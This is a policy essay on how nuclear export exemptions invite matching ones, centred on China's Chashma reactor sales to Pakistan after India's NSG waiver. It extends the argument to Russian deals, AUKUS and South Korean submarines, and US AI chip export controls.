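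Dahl (2012) reported that Western governments raised the matter again in Seattle in June 2012 and that China again rebuffed them. After news of another reactor deal emerged in 2013, the State Department said that new reactors at Chashma appeared "to extend beyond the cooperation that was 'grandfathered'" (Washington Free Beacon, *China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement*). A spokesman had used almost exactly the same sentence in June 2010. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that the American position was still that only the first two reactors are consistent with China's commitments.

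### Why the objections stayed mild

Fred McGoldrick, who spent thirty years in the US government working partly on nuclear exports, wrote in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that the NSG has no way to settle disputes and cannot punish or expel a member that breaks its guidelines. The group also decides by consensus, so China would have had to agree to any decision against itself.

Governments could still have acted outside the group. Hibbs pointed out that China needed uranium from Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan, and support from foreign companies to keep building and exporting reactors. The United States had an opportunity to do so when its nuclear cooperation agreement with China came up for renewal in 2015. An expert witness told Congress that China was taking "a rather expansive interpretation" of the grandfathering exceptions, according to ExchangeMonitor. The two governments renewed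 the agreement anyway. Westinghouse, an American company, had sold China four reactors in 2007, so cutting off trade would have hurt American business too.

The United States also had higher priorities with China. Hibbs listed Chinese support for UN sanctions on Iran, pressure on North Korea and a stronger Chinese currency. The White House was also trying to repair relations after a poor winter that followed an American arms sale to Taiwan. The need for China's vote on Iran explains American caution in early 2010 better than what came later, because the new UN sanctions were already in place when Van Diepen testified in July. But the United States still needed China to enforce them, and at the same hearing Van Diepen complained that Chinese companies were doing far too much business that aided proliferation.

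The United States depended on Pakistan for supplies in the Afghan war and for help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Joshi thinks this dependence probably mattered more in Washington than Pakistan's electricity shortage, which American officials mentioned more readily.

Hibbs thought the Indian waiver had also made complaining harder, since the United States had pressed China to let it through and China could reasonably expect the same tolerance. President Barack Obama announced his support for Indian membership of the NSG in November 2010, and at the Noordwijk meeting the United States submitted a "Food for Thought" paper on how to bring India in, according to the Arms Control Association. The American delegation was thus objecting to China's treatment of Pakistan while seeking a second concession for India, which would need China's consent.

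The protests over China's reactor sales to Pakistan might well have failed even without the waiver for India. In 2001, seven years before the waiver, Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under the safety exception in the guidelines. The United States and others regarded this as a violation, McGoldrick recalls, and Russia had already ignored their questions about a reactor sale to India. American protests failed then even though the United States had no exemption of its own to defend. The waiver did make the protests over Pakistan more embarrassing and probably quieter.

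India asked China only for "clarity and transparency", though it might have been expected to object most. Before the Christchurch meeting, its diplomats had been busy lobbying Russia, France and Germany to postpone an American proposal to deny enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The members put it off for a year. Kanwal Sibal, a former Indian foreign secretary, complained in an article for the Vivekananda International Foundation that India's "largely unconcerned posture" had contributed to the outcome. He also wrote that the Noordwijk meeting had "legitimized" the sale. That goes too far, since the group decided nothing, although China could build the reactors without a decision.

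### Expulsion, a price, or general criteria

A few commentators wanted China expelled from the NSG unless it cancelled the sale. Selig Harrison made the case in the Boston Globe in June 2010, and The Diplomat's *Working with China at NSG* (2011) raised the possibility of a vote. The argument for expulsion is that a rule means little if members can break it and stay in the group. But the group had no procedure for expelling a member, and expulsion would not have stopped the sale.

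Expelling China from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) might also have made its other exports more dangerous. In 2010, 60 percent of the world's reactors under construction were in China, and Chinese companies were investing billions in making equipment they hoped to export. Hibbs feared that China, once outside the group, would feel free to sell sensitive technology and would be less careful about export controls. McGoldrick added that China had taken decades to join the non-proliferation system fully. Both thought expulsion would be a mistake, and they were surely right. China was following most of the NSG's rules, and expelling it for breaking one would have meant losing its cooperation on the others.

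A more popular idea was to accept the two reactors in exchange for concessions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Suppliers in New Zealand* (2010) proposed that if China would not show that an old agreement covered the sale, the members should attach firm conditions to any exemption. Pakistan would declare a halt to nuclear testing, join talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material, and cooperate on nuclear security. China would help protect Pakistan's nuclear sites, alongside the United States. Hibbs thought the security work was the most feasible part, because stolen Pakistani weapons could threaten China as well.

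European diplomats had more modest hopes. One wanted China to promise that Chashma-3 and 4 would be the last reactors it sold without the group's approval, and called the two "possibly a price worth paying" for that. But other governments believed China had already made a similar promise in 2004, and China had no need to make concessions for approval it had not requested. Hibbs speculated in Arms Control Wonk's *Chinese Chashma Poker Chip?* (2013) that China might offer to settle the dispute in exchange for being allowed a fifth reactor at Chashma. That summer, China signed contracts for two large reactors at Karachi without any such settlement.

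McGoldrick wanted a harsher version, in which the members would unanimously press China to apply for an exemption and then reject the application because of Pakistan's record. This would have upheld the rule, but it is hard to imagine China applying on those terms.

Dalton, Hibbs and Perkovich (2011) made the most developed proposal in *A Criteria-Based Approach to Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan*. They suggested that the NSG replace country-by-country exceptions with general conditions under which any state without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civil nuclear trade. China was reviewing its own nuclear plans after the Fukushima accident that March, and they hoped it would pause the Pakistani project too. In return, foreign companies would license modern reactor technology to China, which could then earn more as an exporter than it would from Pakistan.

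Toby Dalton explained the conditions to a group of Chinese experts in Beijing, in a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment. Pakistan would first have to make the commitments India had made, including an Additional Protocol, a halt to testing and strict export controls. It would also have to:

- join the international convention against nuclear terrorism and follow IAEA advice on guarding nuclear material
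- allow foreign experts to review the safety of its plants
- show restraint in producing material for weapons
- do more against terrorist groups operating from its territory

General criteria would have addressed the complaint about discrimination by applying the same conditions to every country. They would also have given Pakistan a reason to change its behaviour, which a permanent ban does not. Dalton also wanted India and Pakistan to face the same criteria and timing for membership. One Chinese expert replied that the United States should lead by example, and another said that China's perfect safety record made an accident unlikely.

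One weakness of the proposal was its condition on weapons material. Dalton admitted that Pakistan, which was expanding its plutonium production, would find a production ban difficult. Dropping the condition would have offered Pakistan roughly India's terms, which critics already thought too generous, but keeping it would have imposed a limit that India, which already had its waiver, did not face. Hibbs also expected "fierce opposition" from governments that regarded the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state as fixed.

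The incentive for China soon weakened considerably too. From late 2011 China maintained that it owned all the intellectual property in its new 1,000-megawatt reactor and could export it without foreign approval. If so, it no longer needed the licences that the plan offered. The NSG did not adopt the criteria, and the common standards for outsiders that its members discussed in 2016 were for membership. Outside experts continued to suggest ways for Pakistan to earn acceptance. Dawn's *Nuclear mainstream* proposed five steps, including limits on producing short-range nuclear delivery systems, but these too asked Pakistan to restrain its weapons programme for a reward it largely did not need.

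### Do the reactors help Pakistan make weapons?

American officials worried about Chashma partly because they thought Pakistan's weapons programme benefited from its civil reactors, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go*. The most direct route would be for Pakistan to extract plutonium from the reactors' used fuel, perhaps at the suspected reprocessing plant next door. But it would have to deceive the inspectors or openly break its agreements, and it would risk losing the Chinese fuel that the reactors need. It would also have little reason to do so, because it already has four uninspected reactors built to produce plutonium for weapons.

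The size of Pakistan's arsenal doesn't suggest that its weapons program needed help from the Chinese reactors. Joshi estimated 90 to 100 weapons in 2011, before Chashma-3 and 4 were running, and the estimate for 2025 is roughly 170. Pakistan's military plants are enough to explain the growth. In 2011 it had one plutonium reactor working at Khushab and was building two more.

Civil reactors could help indirectly by training engineers, whose knowledge no inspector can confine to one site. That is plausible, but Pakistan did not depend on it. According to Kan, the first Khushab reactor started up in April 1998, two years before Chashma-1 entered commercial operation. (Some reports suspected Chinese help at Khushab, which would be a more serious matter than the power stations.)

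Money is harder to trace. Cheap Chinese loans would free funds for weapons if Pakistan had been going to build the reactors anyway, but its officials said they could not have afforded to. The loans, which Pakistan has to repay, therefore paid mostly for reactors it would not otherwise have built. Over the decades the reactors may save the government money on imported fuel, and some of the savings could go to the armed forces, as could savings from a dam or a better electricity grid.

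China has given Pakistan's weapons programme much more useful help than the reactors. In the mid-1990s a subsidiary of CNNC sold Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the bearings of uranium centrifuges, reportedly for $70,000. That sale probably did more for Pakistan's bomb than the $2.37 billion contract for Chashma-3 and 4. American penalties have also focused on this kind of help. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a China-based company for "contributions to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities", and other sanctions have targeted suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme.

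The American authorities did enforce their own export law in one case involving a power reactor. In December 2010 a Shanghai paint company pleaded guilty in a US court to illegally exporting American high-performance coatings to Chashma-2, a reactor whose sale the United States had accepted. The coatings went to the power station, so the case is not evidence of a civil project being used as cover for military purchases, though large civil projects can be used that way.

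India's waiver has a clearer connection to weapons than China's reactor sales do, because imported fuel frees domestic uranium for military use. How much of that uranium India has moved to its weapons programme is unknown. The waiver has added to India's arsenal if India has built more weapons as a result, and to Pakistan's if Pakistan has built more because it expected India to. The reactors at Chashma and Karachi have added little to either arsenal.

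### The stalled treaty on bomb material

A fissile material cutoff treaty, which would end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons, would make both countries' arsenals easier to limit. In 2010 Pakistan was blocking negotiations on the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which, like the NSG, works by consensus. Pakistan cited the US–India deal and the NSG waiver as its reasons.

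At most, the waiver hardened Pakistan's refusal to negotiate a treaty ending the production of nuclear weapons material and made that refusal easier to defend. Governments had been trying to negotiate such a treaty since the 1990s, with little success, and Pakistan also had a military reason to refuse. It was behind India in its capacity to produce weapons material and was building new plants to catch up, so a freeze would have come at a bad time with or without the waiver. The waiver may also have made India's position more comfortable. India had promised to work towards the treaty, and as long as Pakistan blocked the talks, India could keep that promise without limiting its own production.

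The Chinese sales wasted a chance to end the deadlock, though they did not cause it, since Pakistan's complaint was about what India had received. Hibbs had suggested that China and Pakistan open the way to negotiations in return for the two reactors. Many NSG members believed that China was quietly supporting Pakistan's refusal, and China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that had never declared a halt to its own production. Joshi, writing after the Noordwijk meeting, found no sign of the bargain Hibbs had suggested. Once China had agreed to supply the reactors unconditionally, Pakistan did not need to give up anything for them.

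### How much the NSG lost

The Indian waiver did its damage mainly among countries that had followed the rules. At a conference of Non-Proliferation Treaty members in May 2010, many governments warned that nuclear-armed states outside the treaty were getting a better deal than non-nuclear states inside it. The final document, adopted by consensus, restated that new nuclear supply should require full-scope safeguards and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. Hibbs understood this to rule out exemptions for Pakistan and Israel. China, a party to the treaty, joined the consensus while preparing the sale to Pakistan.

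The Chinese sales weakened the group's ability to hold members to its rules. The exemption for India had at least gone through a procedure in which any member government could refuse and the result was public, whereas China decided for itself that the rules permitted its sales to Pakistan, and the other members could only ask questions. Russia had done much the same for India, relying on a 1988 agreement that, by McGoldrick's account, contained no commitment to supply anything. He blames the United States, Russia and China for undermining full-scope safeguards, but he doesn't consider the American exemption the first or the worst assault on that norm. He thinks the Chinese plan could make the norm "meaningless".

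Pakistan's nuclear planners had hoped that other suppliers would follow China, but none has sold Pakistan a power reactor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) also continued to make rules. At Noordwijk, its members adopted restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing technology that India had helped to delay the year before. These exclude countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including India (WISE International's *New NSG guidelines limit India's access to sensitive nuclear technology*). IDSA's *NSG Plenary Meeting* reports that members had also agreed 54 amendments in a review of their control lists by June 2013, but it calls China's trade with Pakistan a "chronic weakness" of the group.

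The NSG can still agree on technical controls, and most members still apply the full-scope rule, but the group has failed to make a major power apply it to a favoured partner. Russia had exposed that weakness by 2001, before the waiver, but the waiver made the United States a less convincing critic of it. Zia Mian and Daryl Kimball had warned on the first day of the Christchurch meeting that ignoring the Chinese sale would weaken the group, as would approving it (Ploughshares Fund's *Nuclear Suppliers Group Must Act Responsibly, Experts Say* (2010)). The group's silence also left members with less information about China's sales to Pakistan than about transfers to India. Under the waiver, members report to one another each year on the transfers to India that they have approved, whereas in March 2011, with the foundations of Chashma-3 about to be dug, the United States was still asking China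 what it intended to sell.

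## Does one exemption invite another? The argument and other nuclear cases

India's waiver probably made it easier for China to sell Pakistan Chashma-3 and 4, but one sale cannot show that exemptions generally lead rivals to respond in kind. The general argument concerns patrons, the states that supply a strategic technology, and clients, the partners that depend on them for it:

1. When a patron wins an exemption for its client, breaking the same rule becomes cheaper for other suppliers.
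2. A rival patron has a client with a similar claim.
3. The rival can supply what that client wants.
4. The governments that might object have reasons not to.
5. So the rival gives its own client a counter-exemption, meaning an exemption in answer to the earlier one.

### Objections to the argument

An exemption does not always make the next breach easier. The whole Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) approved India's waiver, so the United States could tell China to apply for one too. Governments that have given way once may also defend the rest of the rule harder, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in May 2010 when they restated the demand for full-scope safeguards. And India's waiver let every NSG member sell to India, which gave China a small stake in keeping the arrangement orderly. But a government that has just bent a rule for its own client has less credibility when it objects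 to the next breach.

Whether two clients have similar claims is always debatable, and Pakistan's critics could point to the Khan network. But a rival that acts alone decides for itself whether the claims are similar, so a weak resemblance may be enough. A bigger difficulty for the argument is that a rival may have no suitable client. Only India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty with nuclear programmes of any size, and North Korea had left it. Israel's main patron is the United States itself. In 2008 China and Pakistan were therefore almost the only pair to which the argument could apply. A rule that restricts dozens of buyers, as limits on AI chips can, gives rivals more clients they could exempt in return.

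The rival may also lack the reactor its customer wants. China could not offer Pakistan a 1,000-megawatt reactor of its own until years after Pakistan first wanted one. A rival in that position can only respond late, and by then it may have other reasons to sell.

Governments may choose not to object for reasons unrelated to the earlier exemption. In 2010 the United States wanted China's vote on Iran and Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and it would have wanted both even if India had never received a waiver. Sales can also go ahead when governments do speak up. Ten governments questioned China at Christchurch, and China went ahead because none of them penalized it. A more accurate premise is that nobody is both able and willing to penalize the breach.

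Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises show that a breach has become possible and would do the rival less harm than before, but the rival must also think the sale is worth the harm that remains. It might prefer to demand a favour elsewhere, or to make its own sales to the newly exempted client.

### A worked example

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a sale is worth 4 to the rival, counting money, influence and anything else it cares about. It would lose 6 by breaking the rule, through protests, lost cooperation and damage to a rule it finds useful against others. Selling would leave it 2 worse off, so it holds back. Then another power wins an exemption for its own client, and the loss from breaking the rule falls to 3. The rival would now gain 1 by selling, so it sells.

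The exemption tips the decision only if the sale is worth between 3 and 6:

| Worth of the sale | Net gain before the exemption (cost 6) | Net gain after it (cost 3) | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −1 | Never sells |
| 4 | −2 | +1 | Sells only after the exemption |
| 7 | +1 | +4 | Sells either way |

A sale that follows an exemption does not prove that the exemption caused it. The rival sells after an exemption if the sale is worth more than 3, but would have sold without one if it were worth more than 6. Someone who knows only that the sale happened cannot tell whether it was worth 4, and so depended on the exemption, or 7, and would have happened anyway. If this observer considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, the chance of a sale is seven-tenths with the exemption and four-tenths without it. On that assumption, the exemption caused three of every seven sales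 that follow it, or about 43 percent. A different starting assumption would give a different share.

If the rival had turned down the same sale earlier, that would suggest it valued the sale at less than 6. But the value may have risen since then, perhaps because the client ran into a financial crisis, as Pakistan did in 2008. The rival may also have been waiting for the exemption. If it expected the exemption soon, it might well have delayed a sale it would have made anyway, since a sale worth 7 would bring a gain of 1 immediately but 4 after the exemption. Both doubts apply to China's hesitation in November 2006.

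An exemption can also make the sale more valuable to the patron. A client that sees its enemy rewarded will press its patron for something similar, and the patron has more reason to reassure it. Suppose the exemption raises the value of the sale from 2 to 4 and lowers its downside from 6 to 3. The patron then sells, which it would not have done if only one of the numbers had changed.

### Russia supplied India first

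The chain of exemptions began before 2008. Russia was already supplying India before the United States proposed any waiver, and it relied on both exceptions to the full-scope rule. In 1988 the Soviet Union had agreed to build two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. According to Wagner's *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord* (2000), Russia had argued since the mid-1990s that this deal was exempt because it predated the 1992 rule. The United States disagreed, arguing that the two sides had reached only an understanding, with no official agreement or payment. Russia concluded the sale of the power station anyway in November 2001, at a cost of about $3 billion, according to Dawn's *Russia breaks nuclear boycott on India* (2001).

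Russia's claim was stronger in one respect than the one China later made for its sales to Pakistan. The 1988 understanding was about two reactors of a known size at a known site, whereas the published parts of China's 1986 agreement with Pakistan name no particular reactor.

Russia used the safety exception for the Tarapur power station, which has two small American-built reactors. The United States had stopped fuelling them in 1980, and in August 2000 Russia agreed to supply uranium for their "safe operation". An American official said the deal "does not come close" to meeting the group's safety requirements.

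The NSG held a special meeting on the Tarapur fuel that December. According to IDSA, Russia offered two technical arguments that the reactors could become a radiological hazard. Other members answered that the exception covered only imminent hazards, and that a country able to avert the danger by itself should not use it. The group had no procedure for settling the question. According to the American account in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*, the "overwhelming majority" of members expressed strong concerns. Russia still shipped the fuel in February 2001.

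Russia thus did not need an American example to make exceptions for a favoured partner. China was following the issue, and in 2002 it asked the NSG how the clause on older agreements might apply to trade with India. When China later defended its own sales, its legal argument resembled Russia's case for Kudankulam more than the approach of the United States, which had asked for permission.

Russia's later dealings with India give some support to the idea that one power's exemption makes it easier for another to breach the rules. In 2001 the United States had called on Russia to cancel the Tarapur shipment. It dropped its objection to fuelling the reactors in the joint statement of July 2005, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, India Ink Nuke Cooperation Deal*. In March 2006, the same month that India and the United States reached a further agreement on their deal, Russia agreed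 to send more fuel under the same safety clause, RFE/RL (2006) reported. The supplier, the buyer and the legal justification had not changed, but the most powerful objector had withdrawn. This evidence is limited because the United States now wanted to supply India itself, and it might have objected more strongly to supplies for another country's client.

Russia was more careful about new reactors. In January 2007 it signed a memorandum of intent with India for four more at Kudankulam, but Vladimir Putin later refused to finalize the deal. He told Manmohan Singh that their old agreement, which he dated to 1989, covered only the two units under construction, and that the rest had to wait for India's talks with the IAEA and the NSG (World Nuclear News' *New Kudankulam units put on ice*). Russia signed an agreement for the four reactors in December 2008, three months after the waiver.

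Russia had ignored the objections in 2001 but held back in 2007, perhaps simply because Putin thought the old agreement did not cover further sales. But a waiver for India was also in prospect by then, so Russia had little to lose by waiting, and a new breach might have upset the negotiations. China had held back from its deal with Pakistan in November 2006. Since both suppliers paused while the same waiver was pending, it is somewhat more likely that China, too, was waiting to see what India would get.

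Russia and China then read their old agreements differently. Russia could accept a narrow reading because India was about to become a lawful customer. Pakistan had no such prospect, so a narrow reading would have lost China the sale. A broad reading also suited China commercially. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Western diplomats said in 2010 that China would not push hard for a Pakistani waiver like India's because it would bring Chinese industry no additional benefit. A waiver would have allowed every member to compete for Pakistani orders, while China's claim under its old agreement exempted only China.

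Protests seem to have weakened after the waiver. In 2000, most of the group's 39 members spoke up against a Russian shipment of fuel, if the American description is fair, and the group held a special meeting about it. In 2010, ten of 46 members asked about China's sale of two entire reactors. This difference is consistent with India's exemption having reduced the consequences of breaking the group's rules. But China in 2010 was a more important trading partner than Russia had been in 2000, and governments may have been quieter for that reason alone.

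### Why Pakistan and not Iran

In May 2006, while the Bush administration was seeking legislation for the Indian deal, two analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, warned that exceptions could become precedents. Spring and Dillon (2006) wrote in *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that Russia or China could cite the deal to justify exceptions for clients "such as Iran and Pakistan". China did sell more reactors to Pakistan and mentioned India, but the Indian precedent did not produce a similar exception for Iran.

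The main reason is that Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and so already has to accept full-scope safeguards. The NSG's rule therefore did not block foreign power reactor sales to Iran. Russia was already building a reactor there, at Bushehr, so it had little use for an Indian-style waiver. American complaints about Russia and Iran were also older than the Indian deal. Nuclear Engineering International's *Complaints over Russian fuel shipments* reports that in 2001 the State Department spokesman who protested about the Tarapur fuel also objected to Russia's "sensitive nuclear assistance" to Iran.

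Other governments accused Iran of breaking its commitments, and Spring and Dillon themselves described it as a known violator of its safeguards agreement. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its waiver lifted a condition of trade and did not excuse a treaty violation. A government citing India's waiver to support Iran would have been asking for alleged violations to be excused.

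A waiver like India's would also have given Iran little that it lacked. The most contested part of Iran's programme was uranium enrichment, and India's waiver left in place the guidelines that call for restraint in exporting enrichment technology, even to India. China and Russia, the likely patrons, were also not well placed to request a waiver for Iran. China had agreed with the United States to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and neither country vetoed the new sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on Iran in 2010.

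Iran is therefore a weak counterexample. The argument implies a matching exemption only where the rival has a client that the same rule excludes, and Iran was not such a client. Spring and Dillon had grouped two countries with quite different problems with the nuclear rules.

One proposal to avoid setting a precedent was for the United States to replace its exception for India with general criteria. A country with nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could qualify for civil nuclear trade if it was a stable democracy, had not spread nuclear technology and did not sponsor terrorism. It would also need to separate its civil and military programmes, follow non-aggressive security policies and be willing to consider limits on its arsenal. Its proponents thought India had a good record on most of these points, while Pakistan, then under military rule, plainly failed the criteria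 on democracy and the spread of nuclear technology.

Such criteria would have given the United States a principled reason to refuse Pakistan but would not have bound China, which could easily have seen them as a description of India. Criteria can prevent counter-exemptions only if the rival patron accepts them too. The 2011 Carnegie proposal was better in this respect because the NSG, which includes China, would have had to agree to the conditions.

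### Nuclear-powered submarines

A newer dispute concerns reactors for submarines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid non-nuclear-weapon states from running warships on nuclear fuel, but normal inspections are hard to apply to a military vessel that spends months at sea. Article 14 of the safeguards agreements that Australia and South Korea have with the IAEA therefore allows the state to suspend normal safeguards on such fuel under a separate arrangement with the agency. Because this exception is already written into the agreements, a country can use it without a waiver.

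Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons (Australian Embassy in Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). China says the plan breaks the spirit of the treaty. In *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Shen called it an "unprecedented transfer" of submarine reactors and weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. He wanted all IAEA members to negotiate the safeguards and decide by consensus, which would give China a veto.

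Britain, speaking for the three partners in June 2026, replied that this was a legal use of nuclear power "foreseen by the drafters" of the treaty (Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 7* (2026)). The partners have the better legal argument, since Article 14 would have little purpose if no state could use it. China's point about precedent is harder to dismiss, because another American ally has already followed Australia.

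In November 2025 the United States approved a South Korean plan for nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea formally told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin talks on an Article 14 arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). At the agency's board on 18 November, China's ambassador, Li Song, called the project the second case of its kind after AUKUS and again asked for a decision by all members. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate (Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026)).

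South Korea is using the Australian case as a precedent too. According to Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, it hopes to obtain fuel for submarine reactors through a separate military agreement with the United States instead of revising their civil nuclear agreement, and a South Korean procurement official cited AUKUS as a model. One exemption has thus helped to invite another, but from the same patron, the United States, which can reuse the arguments it made for Australia. North Korea's growing navy also gives South Korea a reason to want the submarines, so AUKUS probably made them easier to request but didn't create the demand.

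The South Korean project is still far from a transfer of nuclear material. South Korea's procurement agency approved a basic strategy in November 2026, with a first launch planned for the mid-2030s. The two governments have held one vice-ministerial consultation but have no agreement on fuel. Frederick Fleitz, a former chief of staff of the US National Security Council, said the commitments "seemed to have stalled". AUKUS has moved further, and the USS Colorado is due to become the first American nuclear-powered submarine deployed in Australia under the pact (China Military Online, *With US, UK deploying nuclear submarines to Australia*, 2026). But the Colorado belongs to the US Navy, so its deployment does not give Australia a reactor.

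### Have Russia or China answered in kind?

Both governments have objected to AUKUS. In September 2026 Andrei Belousov, a Russian ambassador-at-large, said that developing AUKUS further could undermine stability in the Asia-Pacific and beyond (RIA Novosti's *Развитие партнерства AUKUS чревато подрывом стабильности в АТР, заявил МИД* (2026)). The closest thing to a matching exemption would be Russian help with the roughly 8,700-ton nuclear-powered submarine that North Korea revealed in 2025.

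The evidence that Russia helped North Korea is suggestive but unconfirmed. In September 2025 South Korea's military said it had intelligence that Russia had supplied North Korea with two or three propulsion modules, reportedly taken from retired submarines and including a reactor, a turbine and a cooling system. The military was still checking the information. An expert quoted in Defense News' *Experts worry about nuclear quid pro quo* (2026) was "very skeptical". 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North Korea's Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026) examines the Ursa Major, a Russian cargo ship that sank off Cartagena in December 2024 on its way from St Petersburg to Vladivostok. The ship was reportedly carrying undeclared heavy containers. Retired submarines that could have supplied reactors lie near both ports. 38 North thinks it is too early to verify a transfer of whole reactors but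 says at least some technology or parts may have been transferred.

By December 2026 the exterior of North Korea's nuclear-powered submarine appeared nearly complete. South Korean military intelligence told a legislator that it and the United States were still tracking "possible technical assistance from Russia", but gave no details about a reactor (The Korea Times' *N. Korea appears to be nearing exterior completion of nuclear-powered sub* (2026)).

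Even if Russia did supply North Korea with a reactor, it probably did so in return for troops and weapons for the war in Ukraine. North Korea has sent more than 16,000 soldiers to Russia since October 2024, and 38 North argues that closer ties keep troops and weapons coming while giving Russia leverage over China. CSIS's *North Korea Announces Nuclear-Powered Submarine Development* contrasts the cooperation with Soviet reluctance to give North Korea such advanced weapons technology during the Cold War. The Ursa Major sank eleven months before the United States approved South Korea's plan, so any reactor on board was not a response to that decision. It could have been a response to AUKUS, but the war is a simpler explanation and better accounts for the change since the Cold War.

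On the fifth anniversary of AUKUS, North Korea's own state media accused the United States of building a "nuclear submarine alliance" and used this to justify North Korea's weapons, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea says US-driven nuclear submarine push justifies its own weapons buildup* (2026). But North Korea's complaint does not show what motivates Russia. Russia also leased nuclear-powered submarines to India in the 2010s, before AUKUS existed. As with Kudankulam, it was willing to share sensitive technology with a partner without an American precedent.

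In its 2026 statements, China asks that all IAEA members have control over the submarine plans, and does not claim an equal right for a partner of its own. Pakistan would be an obvious candidate, because India has leased submarines from Russia. But a naval reactor is much more sensitive than a power station, and offering one now would ruin China's case at the IAEA. China was in a similar position in 2006, and it went ahead with reactor sales to Pakistan only after India's waiver had passed.

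The lack of a matching Chinese exemption so far is therefore only weak evidence against the argument that exemptions invite matching ones. If the IAEA concludes arrangements with Australia and South Korea over China's objections, China will have less reason to hold back. Even then, it might not want to share a naval reactor with another country.

### When a rival matches an exemption

For one exemption to invite another, the same rule has to exclude the rival supplier's client on similar grounds. Pakistan met that condition and Iran did not. The rival must also already want the sale, but not so much that it would have gone ahead without the first exemption. An exemption for another country's client rarely creates that desire, and China wanted to sell reactors to Pakistan before the US–India deal.

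A rival is more likely to act when it can decide alone and has an ambiguous clause to rely on, as China had in paragraph 4(c). If China had needed a positive vote, Pakistan would have received nothing. A rival is also more likely to act when it has no lawful alternative. Once Russia seemed likely to get permission to sell India more reactors, it waited for that permission.

To match an exemption, a rival must have the product to sell and, if the client is poor, be able to offer credit. Other governments must also be unwilling to penalize the rival seriously, either because they took part in the first exemption or because they need its help with something else. While the rival still hopes to stop or limit the first exemption, making its own would weaken its argument, so it is more likely to act after that effort has failed.

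Of these nuclear cases, only China's sale of Chashma-3 and 4 appears to meet all the conditions, and the waiver the United States won for India may only have brought that sale forward. Exemptions have spread more readily in other ways. France and Russia used the same waiver to sell to India themselves, and South Korea is asking the United States for what Australia received. A government deciding whether to grant an exemption should therefore expect requests from its allies at least as soon as a response from its rival.

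## Exemptions in the supply of AI chips and models today

The United States now decides which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips, somewhat as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) decides which may buy reactors. These chips are used to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. But no rule like the NSG's binds both the United States and China. The United States relaxes its own law when it licenses chips for a partner. China breaks no commitment when it competes for customers by offering them chips, so it doesn't need an exemption or a precedent for one.

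### A national rule with worldwide reach

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It did not need consent from China or anyone else. The closest equivalent to the NSG for such goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on arms and dual-use technology, and China is not a member.

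A government can change its own rule quickly, whereas ending India's waiver would take a consensus of the NSG. The Commerce Department changed its policy on AI chips at least five times between January 2025 and November 2026, so a partner that receives chips under one policy can't be sure of receiving more under the next.

American law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In May 2025 the bureau went further and announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, according to Snyder's *BIS rescinds Biden Administration's AI diffusion export control rule* (2025). The bureau reasoned that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had probably made them with American technology and without the required licence. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that the bureau updated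 its press release three days later. The new version warned companies of the risks of using the chips but no longer called every use a violation.

Under the bureau's theory, a data centre in a third country could break American law by installing Chinese chips. China would still not be breaking any commitment, because it never accepted the American rule. The threat puts pressure on the buyer, who may also want Nvidia's chips and must worry about losing access to them.

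### The tiers of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was the most systematic American attempt to ration AI chips. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three groups.

Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bureau chose these partners because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. The existing strict controls stayed in place for China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and for Macau.

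All other countries, including India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Israel, were in a middle group. Their buyers could get small quantities after the exporter notified the bureau, and larger quantities up to a national cap for 2025 to 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts the cap at 50,000 chips per country, which an agreement with the US government could double. A company could also get many more by accepting verifiable security measures and becoming a "validated end user".

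The diffusion rule resembled the general criteria that some experts had wanted the NSG to adopt for Pakistan, because a company outside the 18 favoured countries could see what it had to do to qualify. The rule was vaguer for governments and did not specify how good a country's controls had to be for it to join the 18. The published list also gave every country left off it a reason to complain.

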